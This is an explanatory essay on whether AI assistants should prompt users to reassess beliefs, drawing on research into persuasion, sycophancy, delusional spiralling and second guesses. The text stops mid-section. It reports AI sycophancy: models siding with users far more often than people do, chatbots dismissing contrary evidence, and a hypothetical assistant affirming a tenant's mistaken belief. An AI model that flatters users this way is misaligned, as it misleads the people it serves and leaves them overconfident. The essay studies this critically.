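# Should AI assistants periodically prompt users to reassess beliefs formed during a conversation?

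## What a reassessment prompt is and what it should improve

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for facts, advice and second opinions, and in doing so they form new beliefs and drop old ones. Some of the new beliefs are false, and people hold others more firmly than the evidence allows. One proposed remedy is the reassessment prompt, which is a message the user didn't request that asks them to reconsider a belief or how sure they are of it.

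In a hypothetical case, a tenant receives an electricity bill that is twice the last one. She doesn't notice that the new bill covers 61 days and the old one covered 30. She pastes both into an assistant and asks whether her new smart meter could be faulty. The assistant also overlooks the dates, and explains how meters sometimes misread. When she recalls that the engineer who fitted the meter seemed rushed, the assistant calls this a reasonable cause for concern. She adds that a neighbour has complained about his meter too, and the assistant counts that as further support. After a dozen messages, she puts the chance of a faulty meter at 90% and is drafting a letter refusing to pay.

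An assistant could invite her to think again in at least four ways.

| Prompt | Possible wording | When it appears | What it tells her about the meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-schedule reminder | "You have sent twelve messages. Have you come to believe anything that deserves another look?" | After a set number of messages | Nothing |
| Triggered question | "What would this bill look like if the meter were working properly?" | When the system detects that her claim fits badly with the dates on the bills | Nothing directly, but it points to the right place |
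| Request for a confidence rating | "From 0 to 100, how sure are you that the meter is faulty?" | On a schedule or on a trigger | Nothing |
| Counterargument with evidence | "This bill covers 61 days and the last one 30, so a working meter would also have doubled the charge. Does that change your view?" | Once the system has found the evidence | The fact that matters most |

A prompt's timing and content are separate choices. A fixed-schedule prompt appears after a set time or number of messages. A triggered prompt appears only when the system detects a reason for it, such as a claim that conflicts with the evidence. Either type could contain a bare question, a rating scale or an argument.

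The four prompts differ from break reminders, which concern how long a user has spent rather than what she believes. They also differ from warning labels, such as a standing notice that AI makes mistakes, which applies equally to every sentence on the screen and requires no response. They are most similar to plain correction, in which the assistant says that the meter is probably fine and explains why. The counterargument in the table contains the same fact but leaves the tenant to draw the conclusion. That difference may be small in practice, and when the assistant knows the answer, it is fair to ask why it shouldn't just give it.

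If these prompts work, they do so through metacognition, which means monitoring and steering one's own thinking, including judging how well one knows something. Many also add friction, which means deliberately slowing the interaction to make the user think before going on. If the tenant had to enter her rating before she could send another message, the request would become a cognitive forcing function, a form of friction that requires a mental step before the user can proceed. Habituation and reactance could undo the benefit. Habituation means that people respond less to a message as it is repeated, and reactance means that they resist when they feel something is restricting their freedom to choose or think.

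### How conversation moves beliefs

The tenant's assistant told her nothing false, yet she ended up nearly certain. Research on persuasion partly explains why. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, in which language models were instructed to argue for a political position. A conversation moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. Much of the effect came from facts, or what looked like facts. Telling the model to supply information made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so users can't assume that a detailed answer is true.

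*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) is a preregistered study of how a single AI reply affects beliefs. In it, 304 adults in the US each judged 24 statements, half of them factual claims and half opinions. Participants marked their belief on a slider from 0 to 100 that could not be left at 50, read a pre-written AI response, and then set the slider again. The responses were hedged, neutral or emphatic in tone, and gave either one source and one key fact or at least two of each plus statistics. A "switch" meant crossing the midpoint, and the "shift" was the distance moved towards the AI's side.

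High detail multiplied the odds of a switch by about 2.4 (a coefficient of 0.87 in the logistic model), and a neutral tone multiplied them by about 2.1 compared with a hedged one (0.76). Emphatic wording did not reliably produce more switches than hedging, but the average shift was larger, at 13.2 points compared with 10.6 for hedged replies. Neutral replies produced the largest average shift, 15.6 points, and detail added about 3.7 points. People who began with strong beliefs moved less.

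Whether this movement was good depended on the task. The AI was always right about the factual claims, and the share of participants' stances that were correct rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. On the opinions, the experimenters assigned the AI to support the participant half the time and oppose them the other half. Agreement with the assigned side still rose from 50.0% to 65.2%, nearly as large a gain. The study has clear limits as a guide to real use because participants read one prepared reply and could not ask follow-up questions, and Wu and colleagues did not check whether the changes lasted.

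In both experiments, the AI takes a position of its own. The tenant instead encountered sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users when the facts do not warrant it. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how agreement can mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose someone tries to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 and guesses "goes up by two". If the assistant then offers 8, 10, 12, the guess looks more likely to be right. But the assistant picked that example to fit the guess, so the person learns almost nothing from it about the real rule, which in their experiment was "all three numbers are even". Of the participants who worked with an unmodified GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, against 29.5% of those who saw random sequences that obeyed it. The unmodified model also inflated participants' confidence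 about as much as a model instructed to be agreeable. In extreme cases, repeated guesses and agreement may contribute to what researchers call delusional spiralling.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, provides the largest body of evidence on how sycophancy affects personal judgements. It reports three experiments with 2,405 people; a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two, with 1,604. The paper also compares how often 11 models and human respondents endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On requests for everyday advice, the models did so about 48% more often. A further test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. The community had ruled against the writer in every post, but the models sided with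 the writer in 51% of them.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds of live chat with a model set up to do one or the other. Participants in all three then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the situation.

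| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right", affirming vs disapproving AI | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply warm or machine-like | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effect is smaller in more realistic settings, but it does not disappear. Neither a cooler tone nor knowing that an AI wrote the reply detectably changed it. Participants also rated the affirming replies as better, trusted their source more, and were 13% more inclined to return, so developers have little commercial reason to stop their assistants from giving such replies.

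Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, however, so the gap between the groups might come from flattery pushing one group up, disapproval pulling the other down, or both. When they tried neutral replies, people often read them as approval. This complicates prompt design, because it suggests that an assistant that merely refrains from comment may still leave the user feeling endorsed.

### Taking over a belief without judging it

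Another worry is how people come to hold a belief, whatever its content. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe people handing over to an AI the work of forming and upholding a belief. They say this happens when a person holds a belief at least partly because of how the AI framed or recommended it, the person then reasons from it or acts on it, and the belief persists and guides their conduct in other settings. In one of their examples, a user asks for help wording a message to a partner, and the AI remarks in passing that the partner's behaviour was inconsiderate. The user starts an argument on that basis and later makes decisions about the relationship based on the idea that the partner lacks respect for them.

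The paper distinguishes this from delegation, in which someone has an AI collect the arguments for and against a policy but makes up their own mind. On its account, a person can offload a belief and still feel they reached it alone. If that is right, asking users whether they have thought something through will not always reveal whether they have. The paper is conceptual, but other researchers have measured behaviour that looks much like the first stage it describes.

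Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning puzzles that tempt the solver towards a wrong answer. Some participants could consult an AI assistant, which the experimenters had set to give correct answers on some puzzles and confident but wrong answers on others. In the first study, with 359 participants, those who consulted the assistant on a puzzle where it was wrong adopted its answer 79.8% of the time. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Access to the assistant raised confidence by 11.7 percentage points, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this reliance on the assistant "cognitive surrender". The label may be a little strong, because some participants were evidently checking the answers: they overrode 20.2%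 of the wrong ones and 7.3% of the right ones.

People are also less willing to say they don't know when they can consult an AI. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked about obscure visual details in films, chosen so that the AI's advice would usually be wrong. In one of their five experiments, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 3% of the time. In a later experiment, a small payment for right answers and an equal fine for wrong ones did not restore the willingness to decline. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence that an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone.

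People should not always judge for themselves. According to Shaw and Nave's figures, access to the assistant raises average accuracy as long as the assistant is right on more than about 36% of the puzzles, and a good assistant is right far more often than that. A prompt that sends users back to their own unaided reasoning could therefore make them more independent but less accurate.

### What counts as better

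The simplest standard is accuracy, the share of a person's beliefs that are true. Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Someone who is 80% sure of each of ten things should be right about eight of them. In one of the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, both were worse with AI. Without AI, participants' mean confidence of 29.6 nearly matched the 28% of questions they answered correctly. With AI, their confidence was 75.9 and they answered 10% correctly.

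The Brier score combines the two standards in one number. If *p* is the probability a person assigns to a belief, and *x* is 1 if the belief is true and 0 if it is false, the score is the average of (*p* − *x*)² across their beliefs. Lower is better. A person who is certain of every belief and always right scores 0, while one who assigns 50% to every belief scores 0.25.

Suppose a person holds ten beliefs at 90% confidence and eight are true, which makes them somewhat overconfident. Each true belief contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one 0.9² = 0.81, so the mean squared error is (8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.17. If a prompt lowers their confidence in all ten to 80%, the mean improves slightly to (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16, the best that any uniform change can achieve. If the prompt lowers it to 60%, the mean rises to (8 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.20, so increasing doubt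 does not always improve beliefs.

A prompt that helps people tell their false beliefs from their true ones can improve the score much more. If the same person keeps the eight true beliefs at 90% and lowers only the two false ones to 50%, the score falls to 0.058, about a third of its original value.

Two simpler measures are useful for the many experiments that record only whether people keep or drop a belief. The correction rate is the share of false beliefs that users drop after a prompt, and the loss rate is the share of true beliefs that they drop. A study that reports only the correction rate can make any prompt that raises doubt look good, even if it also leads users to drop true beliefs. Neither rate can be calculated when nobody knows whether the beliefs are true, as with most of the quarrels in the live chats that Cheng and colleagues studied.

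Whether a prompt helps on balance also depends on how many of the beliefs were true to begin with. If eight in ten were true, and keeping a false belief is as bad as losing a true one, the correction rate has to be more than four times the loss rate. A prompt that removed half of the false beliefs would then do net harm if it also removed more than one in eight of the true ones. This is the main argument for using triggers instead of a schedule. If a system could pick out beliefs of which only half were true, the correction rate would only have to exceed the loss rate.

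## What theory predicts about a second look

The correction rate and the loss rate together give a rule for when an assistant should prompt at all. Let *q* be the share of a user's beliefs that are false, *c* the correction rate and *s* the loss rate. If the assistant asks about one belief at random, it has a *qc* chance of correcting a false belief and a (1 − *q*)*s* chance of costing the user a true one. The net gain per prompt, counted in correct beliefs, is

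*qc* − (1 − *q*)*s*

and this is positive only when *q* is greater than *s*/(*c* + *s*).

Suppose prompts lead users to drop a quarter of their false beliefs (*c* = 0.25) and a twentieth of their true ones (*s* = 0.05). All inputs in this example are illustrative. The threshold is then 0.05/0.30, so prompting helps on balance only if more than one belief in six is false. If only 10% are false, prompting users to reassess every belief leaves them worse off. Now suppose a detector flags 60% of false beliefs and 20% of true ones.

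| Per 100 beliefs, 10 of them false | Prompt about all | Prompt about flagged beliefs only |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 | 24 |
| False beliefs among those prompted | 10 | 6 |
| False beliefs corrected | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| True beliefs lost | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Net change in correct beliefs | −2.0 | +0.6 |

This detector turns a loss into a gain even though three quarters of its flags are false alarms. Whether it helps depends on how much more often it flags false beliefs than true ones. Here that ratio has to exceed 1.8, and the detector's is 3. Well-informed users are the hardest to help because fewer of their beliefs are false. If only 5% were false, the ratio would have to exceed 3.8, and the same detector would do slight harm.

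The gain is also small for 24 interruptions. If each prompt is as bad for the user as losing *k* correct beliefs, the threshold rises to (*s* + *k*)/(*c* + *s*). The gain in the example disappears once *k* reaches 0.025, the point at which the user would give up one correct belief to be spared 40 prompts. Higher stakes lower the threshold. If correcting a false belief is worth five times as much as keeping a true one, and *k* is zero, the threshold falls from one in six to one in 26.

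The example assumes that users respond to prompts about flagged beliefs as they would to prompts about any others, which is doubtful. A user may take a triggered prompt as a sign that the system has found a mistake, which would raise both the correction rate and the loss rate.

### The same arithmetic in AI models

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same break-even rule for language models that recheck their own answers. For rechecking to improve accuracy, the correction rate must be more than three times the loss rate when 75% of the initial answers are right, and more than 19 times when 95% are right.

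In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted how often 29 open-weight models corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones when they reconsidered without new information. On BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases. Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if more than about 13% of the initial answers are wrong. Just 11% were, so accuracy fell. Olmo-3.1-32B corrected only 21% of its wrong answers but spoiled just 1.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose. Keeping right answers mattered more than correcting wrong ones. Stronger instructions to switch answers also increased harmful changes more than helpful ones.

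Zhang also tried using a classifier as a detector, to predict from the first answer whether a second look was worthwhile. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, rechecking every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while rechecking selectively raised it to 86.0%. In another case, the classifier prevented a gain of almost 28 points. These results are exploratory, and people may reconsider quite differently from models, but they show that the threshold can matter in practice.

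Prompts on a fixed schedule raise a further problem because they repeat. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the two rates stay constant, repeated rechecking brings accuracy toward *c*/(*c* + *s*) regardless of where it started. With the illustrative rates, that limit is five in six correct. Users who began with 10% of their beliefs false would have 12% false after one round of prompts and about 15.5% after five. This calculation treats dropping a true belief as adopting its false opposite. Real users' rates are also unlikely to stay constant, since habituation alone would lower both. Still, if a prompt harms well-informed users once, there is no inherent reason to expect that repeating it will help them.

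### When software should act unasked

The threshold is a special case of an older rule. In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had just opened, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and could open the calendar unasked. The user either wants this help or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't, which makes four outcomes. Horvitz gave each a utility and compared the expected utility of acting with that of doing nothing. The two are equal at a threshold probability *p*\*, and the program should act only above it:

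*p*\* = harm of acting when unwanted / (harm of acting when unwanted + benefit of acting when wanted)

The same formula applies to a reassessment prompt if "the belief is false" replaces "the user wants help". The benefit of prompting is then *c* − *k* and the harm is *s* + *k*, which again gives (*s* + *k*)/(*c* + *s*).

Horvitz reasoned that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in another task, so the threshold for acting should be higher then. The LookOut team also found that people took longer to be ready for help when the email was longer, so they made the program wait longer before offering it. By the same reasoning, a prompt would probably disrupt the tenant less when she has finished her letter and is about to send it than when she is halfway through a sentence.

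LookOut could also ask the user before acting. Asking typically does less harm than acting when the guess is wrong and less good when it is right, so asking is best when the guess has a middling probability of being right. An assistant could treat users' beliefs the same way, staying silent when an error is unlikely, asking a question when one is plausible, and plainly correcting the user when one is nearly certain.

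The analogy has a weak point, however. LookOut's question works because users know whether they want a meeting, but the tenant doesn't know whether her meter is faulty, so asking her can't settle it. A question helps only if answering it leads her to something her belief doesn't yet reflect.

### How agreement misleads an ideal reasoner

The rule takes the correction and loss rates as given, but predicting them requires an account of how the false beliefs arose. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) models the extreme case, in which long conversations with a chatbot leave people dangerously confident of outlandish things. The user in the model is an ideal Bayesian, who starts with a probability for a claim and revises it after each piece of evidence exactly as probability theory requires. She forgets nothing and does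 not want to be flattered.

Suppose the claim is that the tenant's meter is faulty, that it is in fact fine, and that she starts at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 60% sure that the meter is faulty, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
2. The bot privately draws two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
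3. The bot replies. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply is whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if the bot has to make it up.
4. The user updates her belief, taking the reply for an impartial report.

Each reply multiplies her odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other. To become 99% sure of the falsehood, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral, she needs 12 more replies in favour of it than against it. An impartial bot almost never produces such a lead, because the facts tend to support the truth. A sycophantic bot creates a loop by supporting an opinion she voiced more or less by chance. She becomes more likely to voice it again, and the bot then gives it more support.

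Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy, from no sycophantic replies to only sycophantic replies. They then tried two remedies, restricting the bot to true facts and telling the user that the bot might be sycophantic.

| Bot | User | Catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
| May invent facts | Unaware | Rise with sycophancy, reaching 50% when every reply is sycophantic |
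| True facts only | Unaware | Fewer, but above the impartial baseline even when 10% of replies are sycophantic |
| May invent facts | Informed | Far fewer; above the baseline when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic, then declining |
| True facts only | Informed | Fewer than for an unaware user, but above the baseline from 20% upwards |

They also simulated a bot that invented facts at random, regardless of what the user had said. This bot caused fewer spirals with an unaware user than the sycophantic bot did at every level, so agreeing with the user does harm beyond that caused by the falsehoods.

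The bot can mislead the user with true facts alone because it has two to choose from. When she voices the false view, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two facts supports it, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. A fully sycophantic bot can therefore support her error in most rounds without saying anything untrue, much as the tenant's assistant did.

Knowing about sycophancy helps because the informed user estimates both whether the claim is true and how sycophantic the bot is. If nearly every reply agrees with whatever she last said, she recognises the pattern, discounts the replies and stays near 50% confidence. At moderate levels of sycophancy, a run of agreement could reasonably mean either that the bot is flattering her or that she is right. The bot is informative some of the time, so she would be wrong to ignore it, and in some conversations an unlucky run of replies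 still takes her to 99% confidence. A bot that selects among true facts is harder to detect than one that invents facts, and it misleads the informed user more often.

Two real cases fit this pattern. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks thought he had made a mathematical discovery. Both came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to spiral. The simulated rates depend on settings the researchers chose by hand, so they are not estimates of how often this happens.

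Chandra and colleagues did not simulate a reassessment prompt, but their model of an ideal Bayesian user implies that merely asking her to think again would not change her belief. Her belief already reflects every reply she has received, so she would repeat the calculation and get the same answer. The correction rate and the loss rate would both be zero, and the prompt would only interrupt her. A prompt can change her mind only by giving her new evidence about the claim or by changing what she assumes about the source.

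### Old evidence and new evidence

Batista and Griffiths, whose number-rule experiment showed how agreement inflates confidence, also prove a more general result. Suppose that a person puts forward a guess in proportion to how much she believes it, and the assistant then generates an example from that guess. Each kind of example turns up exactly as often as she already expected, and evidence that matches a reasoner's expectations doesn't move her beliefs on average. If *d*₀ is what she knew at the start and *d*₁ is the assistant's example, then for every hypothesis *h*

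E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

where E is the average over the guesses she might make and the examples she might receive. In a large group of users, the share favouring each hypothesis therefore stays the same. But an individual who keeps putting forward the same guess sees one fitting example after another and becomes surer of it.

Their experiment also included a condition that resembles a counterargument prompt, in which the AI chose sequences that contradicted the participant's current guess. In that condition, 14.1% of participants found the rule, more than with the unmodified model but about half the share that found it with random sequences. Over three rounds, confidence rose by 5.4 points with the unmodified model, fell by 20.6 with the tailored counterexamples and fell by 56.8 with the random sequences. Most participants had the wrong rule, so most of the confidence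 they lost had been unwarranted.

Tailored counterexamples worked less well, possibly because each one rules out a single guess but not similar ones. For example, the sequence 2, 8, 14 refutes "goes up by two" but still fits "goes up in equal steps". More people dropped out of the random-sequence group before giving a final rating, which may have inflated its score. Even so, the comparison suggests that a prompt should use evidence that the assistant did not select to support or oppose the user's belief.

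New information can also make beliefs less accurate. Reitich gave one language model another's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems and asked it to solve them again. When Mistral received solutions from the more accurate Llama 3.2, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones. When Llama 3.2 received Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 wrong answers and changed 114 right ones to wrong. To help, the evidence in a prompt has to be more reliable than the belief it challenges, and a user who already knows the subject better than the assistant may become less accurate by listening to it.

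It may also have to be strong. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe spiralling with an equation for *H*, the logarithm of the odds that the user gives to the delusion. In the simplest version,

d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − 2*r* sinh *H*

where *a* is the strength of the feedback (how much the bot echoes the user, multiplied by how much the user enjoys flattery) and *r* is the strength of the user's own tendency to return to doubt. If *a* is less than 2*r*, any leaning fades back to even odds. If it is greater, even odds become unstable and the user settles into strong conviction one way or the other.

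Suppose that a prompt lowers such a user's confidence in a false belief from 90% to 60%. Her confidence is still above 50%, so in this model it rises again if the flattering conversation resumes. Genuine outside evidence can reverse the model user's conviction if it has enough weight, but a bot that selects true facts to suit her only strengthens the feedback. The model is purely mathematical, and its sharp tipping point may not exist in real people. Still, it gives a reason to prompt users before they become firmly convinced, and to measure their beliefs both immediately after a prompt and some time later.

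Ghosh and colleagues also suggest a way for users to test the chatbot. The user starts several separate chats from a neutral position, leans slightly one way or the other, and sees whether the bot offers conflicting evidence to match each leaning. An assistant could recommend this test in a prompt, and the result would be new evidence even for an ideal Bayesian.

The same assistant may not be reliable at bringing in contrary evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages in its participants' logs ascribed grand significance to the user. When users raised evidence against the shared story, the chatbots sometimes dismissed it. A model behaving this way could easily write a prompt that just agrees with the user again.

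### Evidence that users already have but do not use

One objection is that real users are not ideal Bayesians. They forget evidence, overlook it, and fail to ask about what they haven't been shown. If so, a second look could help even without new evidence, because users could make better use of what they already have.

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested something very close to this. Participants estimated the average of six numbers that a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. An information source then showed them the remaining numbers that agreed with their guess but left out some or all of those that didn't. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it before starting.

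In one round, a participant who had guessed "above" saw 130, 130, 150 and 70, which average 120. But the two hidden numbers had to be below 100, and such numbers averaged 70, so the best estimate of the average of all six was about 103. Enke scored each answer from 0 for the correct inference to 1 for ignoring the hidden numbers entirely. The scores averaged about 0.5, and many participants were at one extreme or the other.

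Enke then added a hint, in the instructions and on the decision screen, to also pay attention to the numbers that the source had not shown. The hint contained no new evidence, yet average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. So the objection is partly right, and the prediction that a second look without new evidence achieves nothing is too strong for real people. Neglect was also greater when the sums were harder, which suggests that users are least likely to think of missing evidence when they are busy with a complicated problem.

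However, the hint worked under favourable conditions. It named the exact mistake, and participants knew how the source selected its numbers, so they could work out what was missing. A user rarely knows what an assistant has left out. Less specific help did not work in the same experiment. Participants who had completed six similar tasks, and had seen the right answer after each round, neglected the hidden numbers as much as before. This suggests that telling users what is missing would help more than only asking whether they are sure.

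Forgetting can also make a second look useful, because it makes a second judgement less dependent on the first. If a person's estimates share a constant error *b* and also vary at random with variance *v*, the average of *n* estimates has an expected squared error of *b*² + *v*/*n*. Averaging more estimates reduces the random part of the error but not the part due to *b*. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, found this pattern when people guessed the number of objects in a container. Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, and the improvement was larger when time had passed between guesses. But the average of many guesses by one person was hardly better than the average of two guesses by different people.

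After a flattering conversation, the one-sided evidence is part of *b*. The tenant could wait a week, reconsider the neighbour's complaint and the engineer's haste, and still conclude that her meter is faulty. A prompt about how many days each bill covers would also give her no new information, because she pasted those details into the chat herself, but it would direct her to the one fact she has not yet used.

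## Laboratory studies of people asked to think again

Enke's hint identified exactly what participants were neglecting, but an assistant often won't know what a user has missed. If it merely suspects that she is too sure of something, it can only ask her to think again in general terms. Psychologists tested several such requests long before chatbots existed and found that the wording mattered a good deal.

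### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible with telling them to consider the opposite of what they believed. They ran two experiments, with 150 participants. In the first, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies that reached opposite conclusions about its effects. People in this position tend to find fault with the study they dislike and accept the other. The consider-the-opposite instruction told participants to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. In the second experiment, participants had to find out what someone's personality was like, a task in which people tend to ask questions that can only confirm their first impression.

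In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced the bias more than the appeal to fairness did. A wish to please the researchers can't easily explain this, because the appeal to fairness made it clearer what they hoped to see. More probably, people told to be fair think they already are. The tenant could answer yes to "Are you being objective about this bill?" without reexamining it, but to answer "What would this bill look like if the meter were working properly?" she would have to consider that possibility.

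The technique also reduces anchoring, the influence of a number on later estimates. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that a suggested value influenced experts less after they had listed arguments against it, so the benefit extends beyond students judging unfamiliar things.

Lord and colleagues measured bias, or how far people's judgements leaned towards what they already thought. They could not show that anyone's view of the death penalty became more accurate, because there was no agreed answer to compare it with. Researchers can make that comparison when questions have numerical answers.

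### Averaging two guesses

Suppose the true value of something is 100 and a person guesses 110. Asked again, she guesses 80. Her guesses are off by 10 and 20, but their average, 95, is off by only 5. If her second guess had been 120, the average would have been 115, which is worse than her first guess. Averaging helps most when the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth.

In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) calculate how wrong a second guess can be before averaging it with the first does harm. If the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth, averaging helps as long as the second guess's error is less than three times the first's. If the true value is 100 and the first guess is 110, any second guess between 70 and 110 helps. If the first guess is 102, the second must fall between 94 and 102. Averaging more easily harms people whose first guess was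 good, much as well-informed users gain least from prompts.

Herzog and Hertwig then asked 101 students at the University of Basel to estimate the years of 40 historical events. About half simply guessed again. The others saw their first guesses and followed a version of the consider-the-opposite instruction, which was to assume that the first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and guess again.

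| First guess averaged with | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Guesses on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's repeated guess | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| The same person's guess after considering the opposite | 4.1 | 13.6% |
| Another participant's first guess | 7.1 | 17.6% |

Arguing with oneself improved accuracy a little over half as much as consulting a random fellow student did. Of the 50 people told to do this, 36 became more accurate and 12 became less accurate.

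The second guesses were not much better than the first. Considering the opposite cut the typical error, which was roughly 130 years, by 4.5 years, with a confidence interval from 1 year worse to 10.4 years better. Most of the benefit came from averaging the two guesses, so a prompt that leads a user to replace her first opinion with her second would lose that benefit.

Probabilities can be averaged too. Suppose the tenant first puts the chance of a faulty meter at 90%, then considers the opposite and says 40%. The average is 65%. If the meter is fine, her two answers have squared errors of 0.81 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.485, and the average has a squared error of 0.4225. If the meter is faulty, the mean for her two answers is 0.185 and the squared error of the average is 0.1225. Either way, using the average gives an expected squared error 0.0625 lower than picking one of her answers at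 random, though if the meter is faulty, her first answer is better still. An assistant could ask for both numbers and suggest a figure in between. People don't always combine their guesses unaided, but Herzog and Hertwig (2014) found them more likely to do so when the instructions had told them to contradict themselves.

Researchers dispute how much the instruction itself adds. Critics who reanalysed the 2009 data point out that the result depends on how often people give the same number twice, which the instruction discourages. With accuracy measures that repeated answers do not affect, the difference between the two groups disappears. People may have some sense of when they can't improve on a first guess. In their reply, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) cite studies, the earliest from 1932, in which averaging one person's estimates improved accuracy. These studies support averaging but don't settle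 whether people need to be told to disagree with themselves.

Waiting before a second guess also helps, as it did when people guessed the number of objects in a container. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked 428 people eight general-knowledge questions, then asked for a second guess either immediately or three weeks later. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as another person's opinion, and a delayed one about a third as much. This favours prompting the user the next day rather than in the next message, if the user can wait.

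### Changing an answer

Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005), in *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy*, studied what happens when students change their answers on multiple-choice exams. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues recount that coders went through the midterm exams of 1,561 psychology students at the University of Illinois and found 3,291 changed answers. Of these, 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and 23% from one wrong answer to another. Overall, the students gained about 850 correct answers, or roughly half a question each. A review of 33 earlier studies found none in which people did worse by changing their answers.

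About three in four students believe the opposite, that sticking with a first answer is better. Wirtz and colleagues attribute this to people regretting a change from a right answer more than a failure to change a wrong one, and remembering it better. In one experiment, participants watched a game-show contestant who either always stuck with a first answer or always switched. Both strategies produced the same score, but participants remembered sticking as more helpful. Users may misjudge reassessment prompts in the same way, remembering one that led them to abandon a true belief better than two that led them to correct false ones.

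The exam figures cover only the answers that students changed, so they don't give a correction rate or a loss rate. If a quarter of the first answers were wrong, for example, there were three right answers for every wrong one, and students must have corrected wrong answers at about six times the rate at which they spoiled right ones. The correction rate also has a weakness, because it counts a change from one wrong answer to another as a success. The student has dropped a false belief in such cases but is no better off.

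More importantly, nobody told these students which answers to change, so they acted on doubts they already had. The results support acting on an existing doubt, but they provide little evidence about whether creating doubt helps. Users' confidence might still be useful for deciding when to prompt them. In *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam?*, an article in The Conversation, a psychologist describes asking students to mark each answer on a real exam as a guess or as known. On the questions that caused the most uncertainty, students who kept their first answer were wrong more than half the time. But a system that prompted only unsure users would not have prompted the tenant, who was 90% sure.

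### A second look at news headlines

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, had some people reconsider every answer, whether they doubted it or not. The 1,012 participants, recruited online, each judged whether 16 headlines from social media were accurate. Half the headlines were true and half false, and half of each group favoured Republicans and half Democrats. About 600 participants judged each headline twice. The first time, they had seven seconds and had to hold a pattern of five dots in memory, which limited how much they could deliberate. They then saw the headline again and answered with no time limit and nothing to memorise. The rest answered once, with no time limit.

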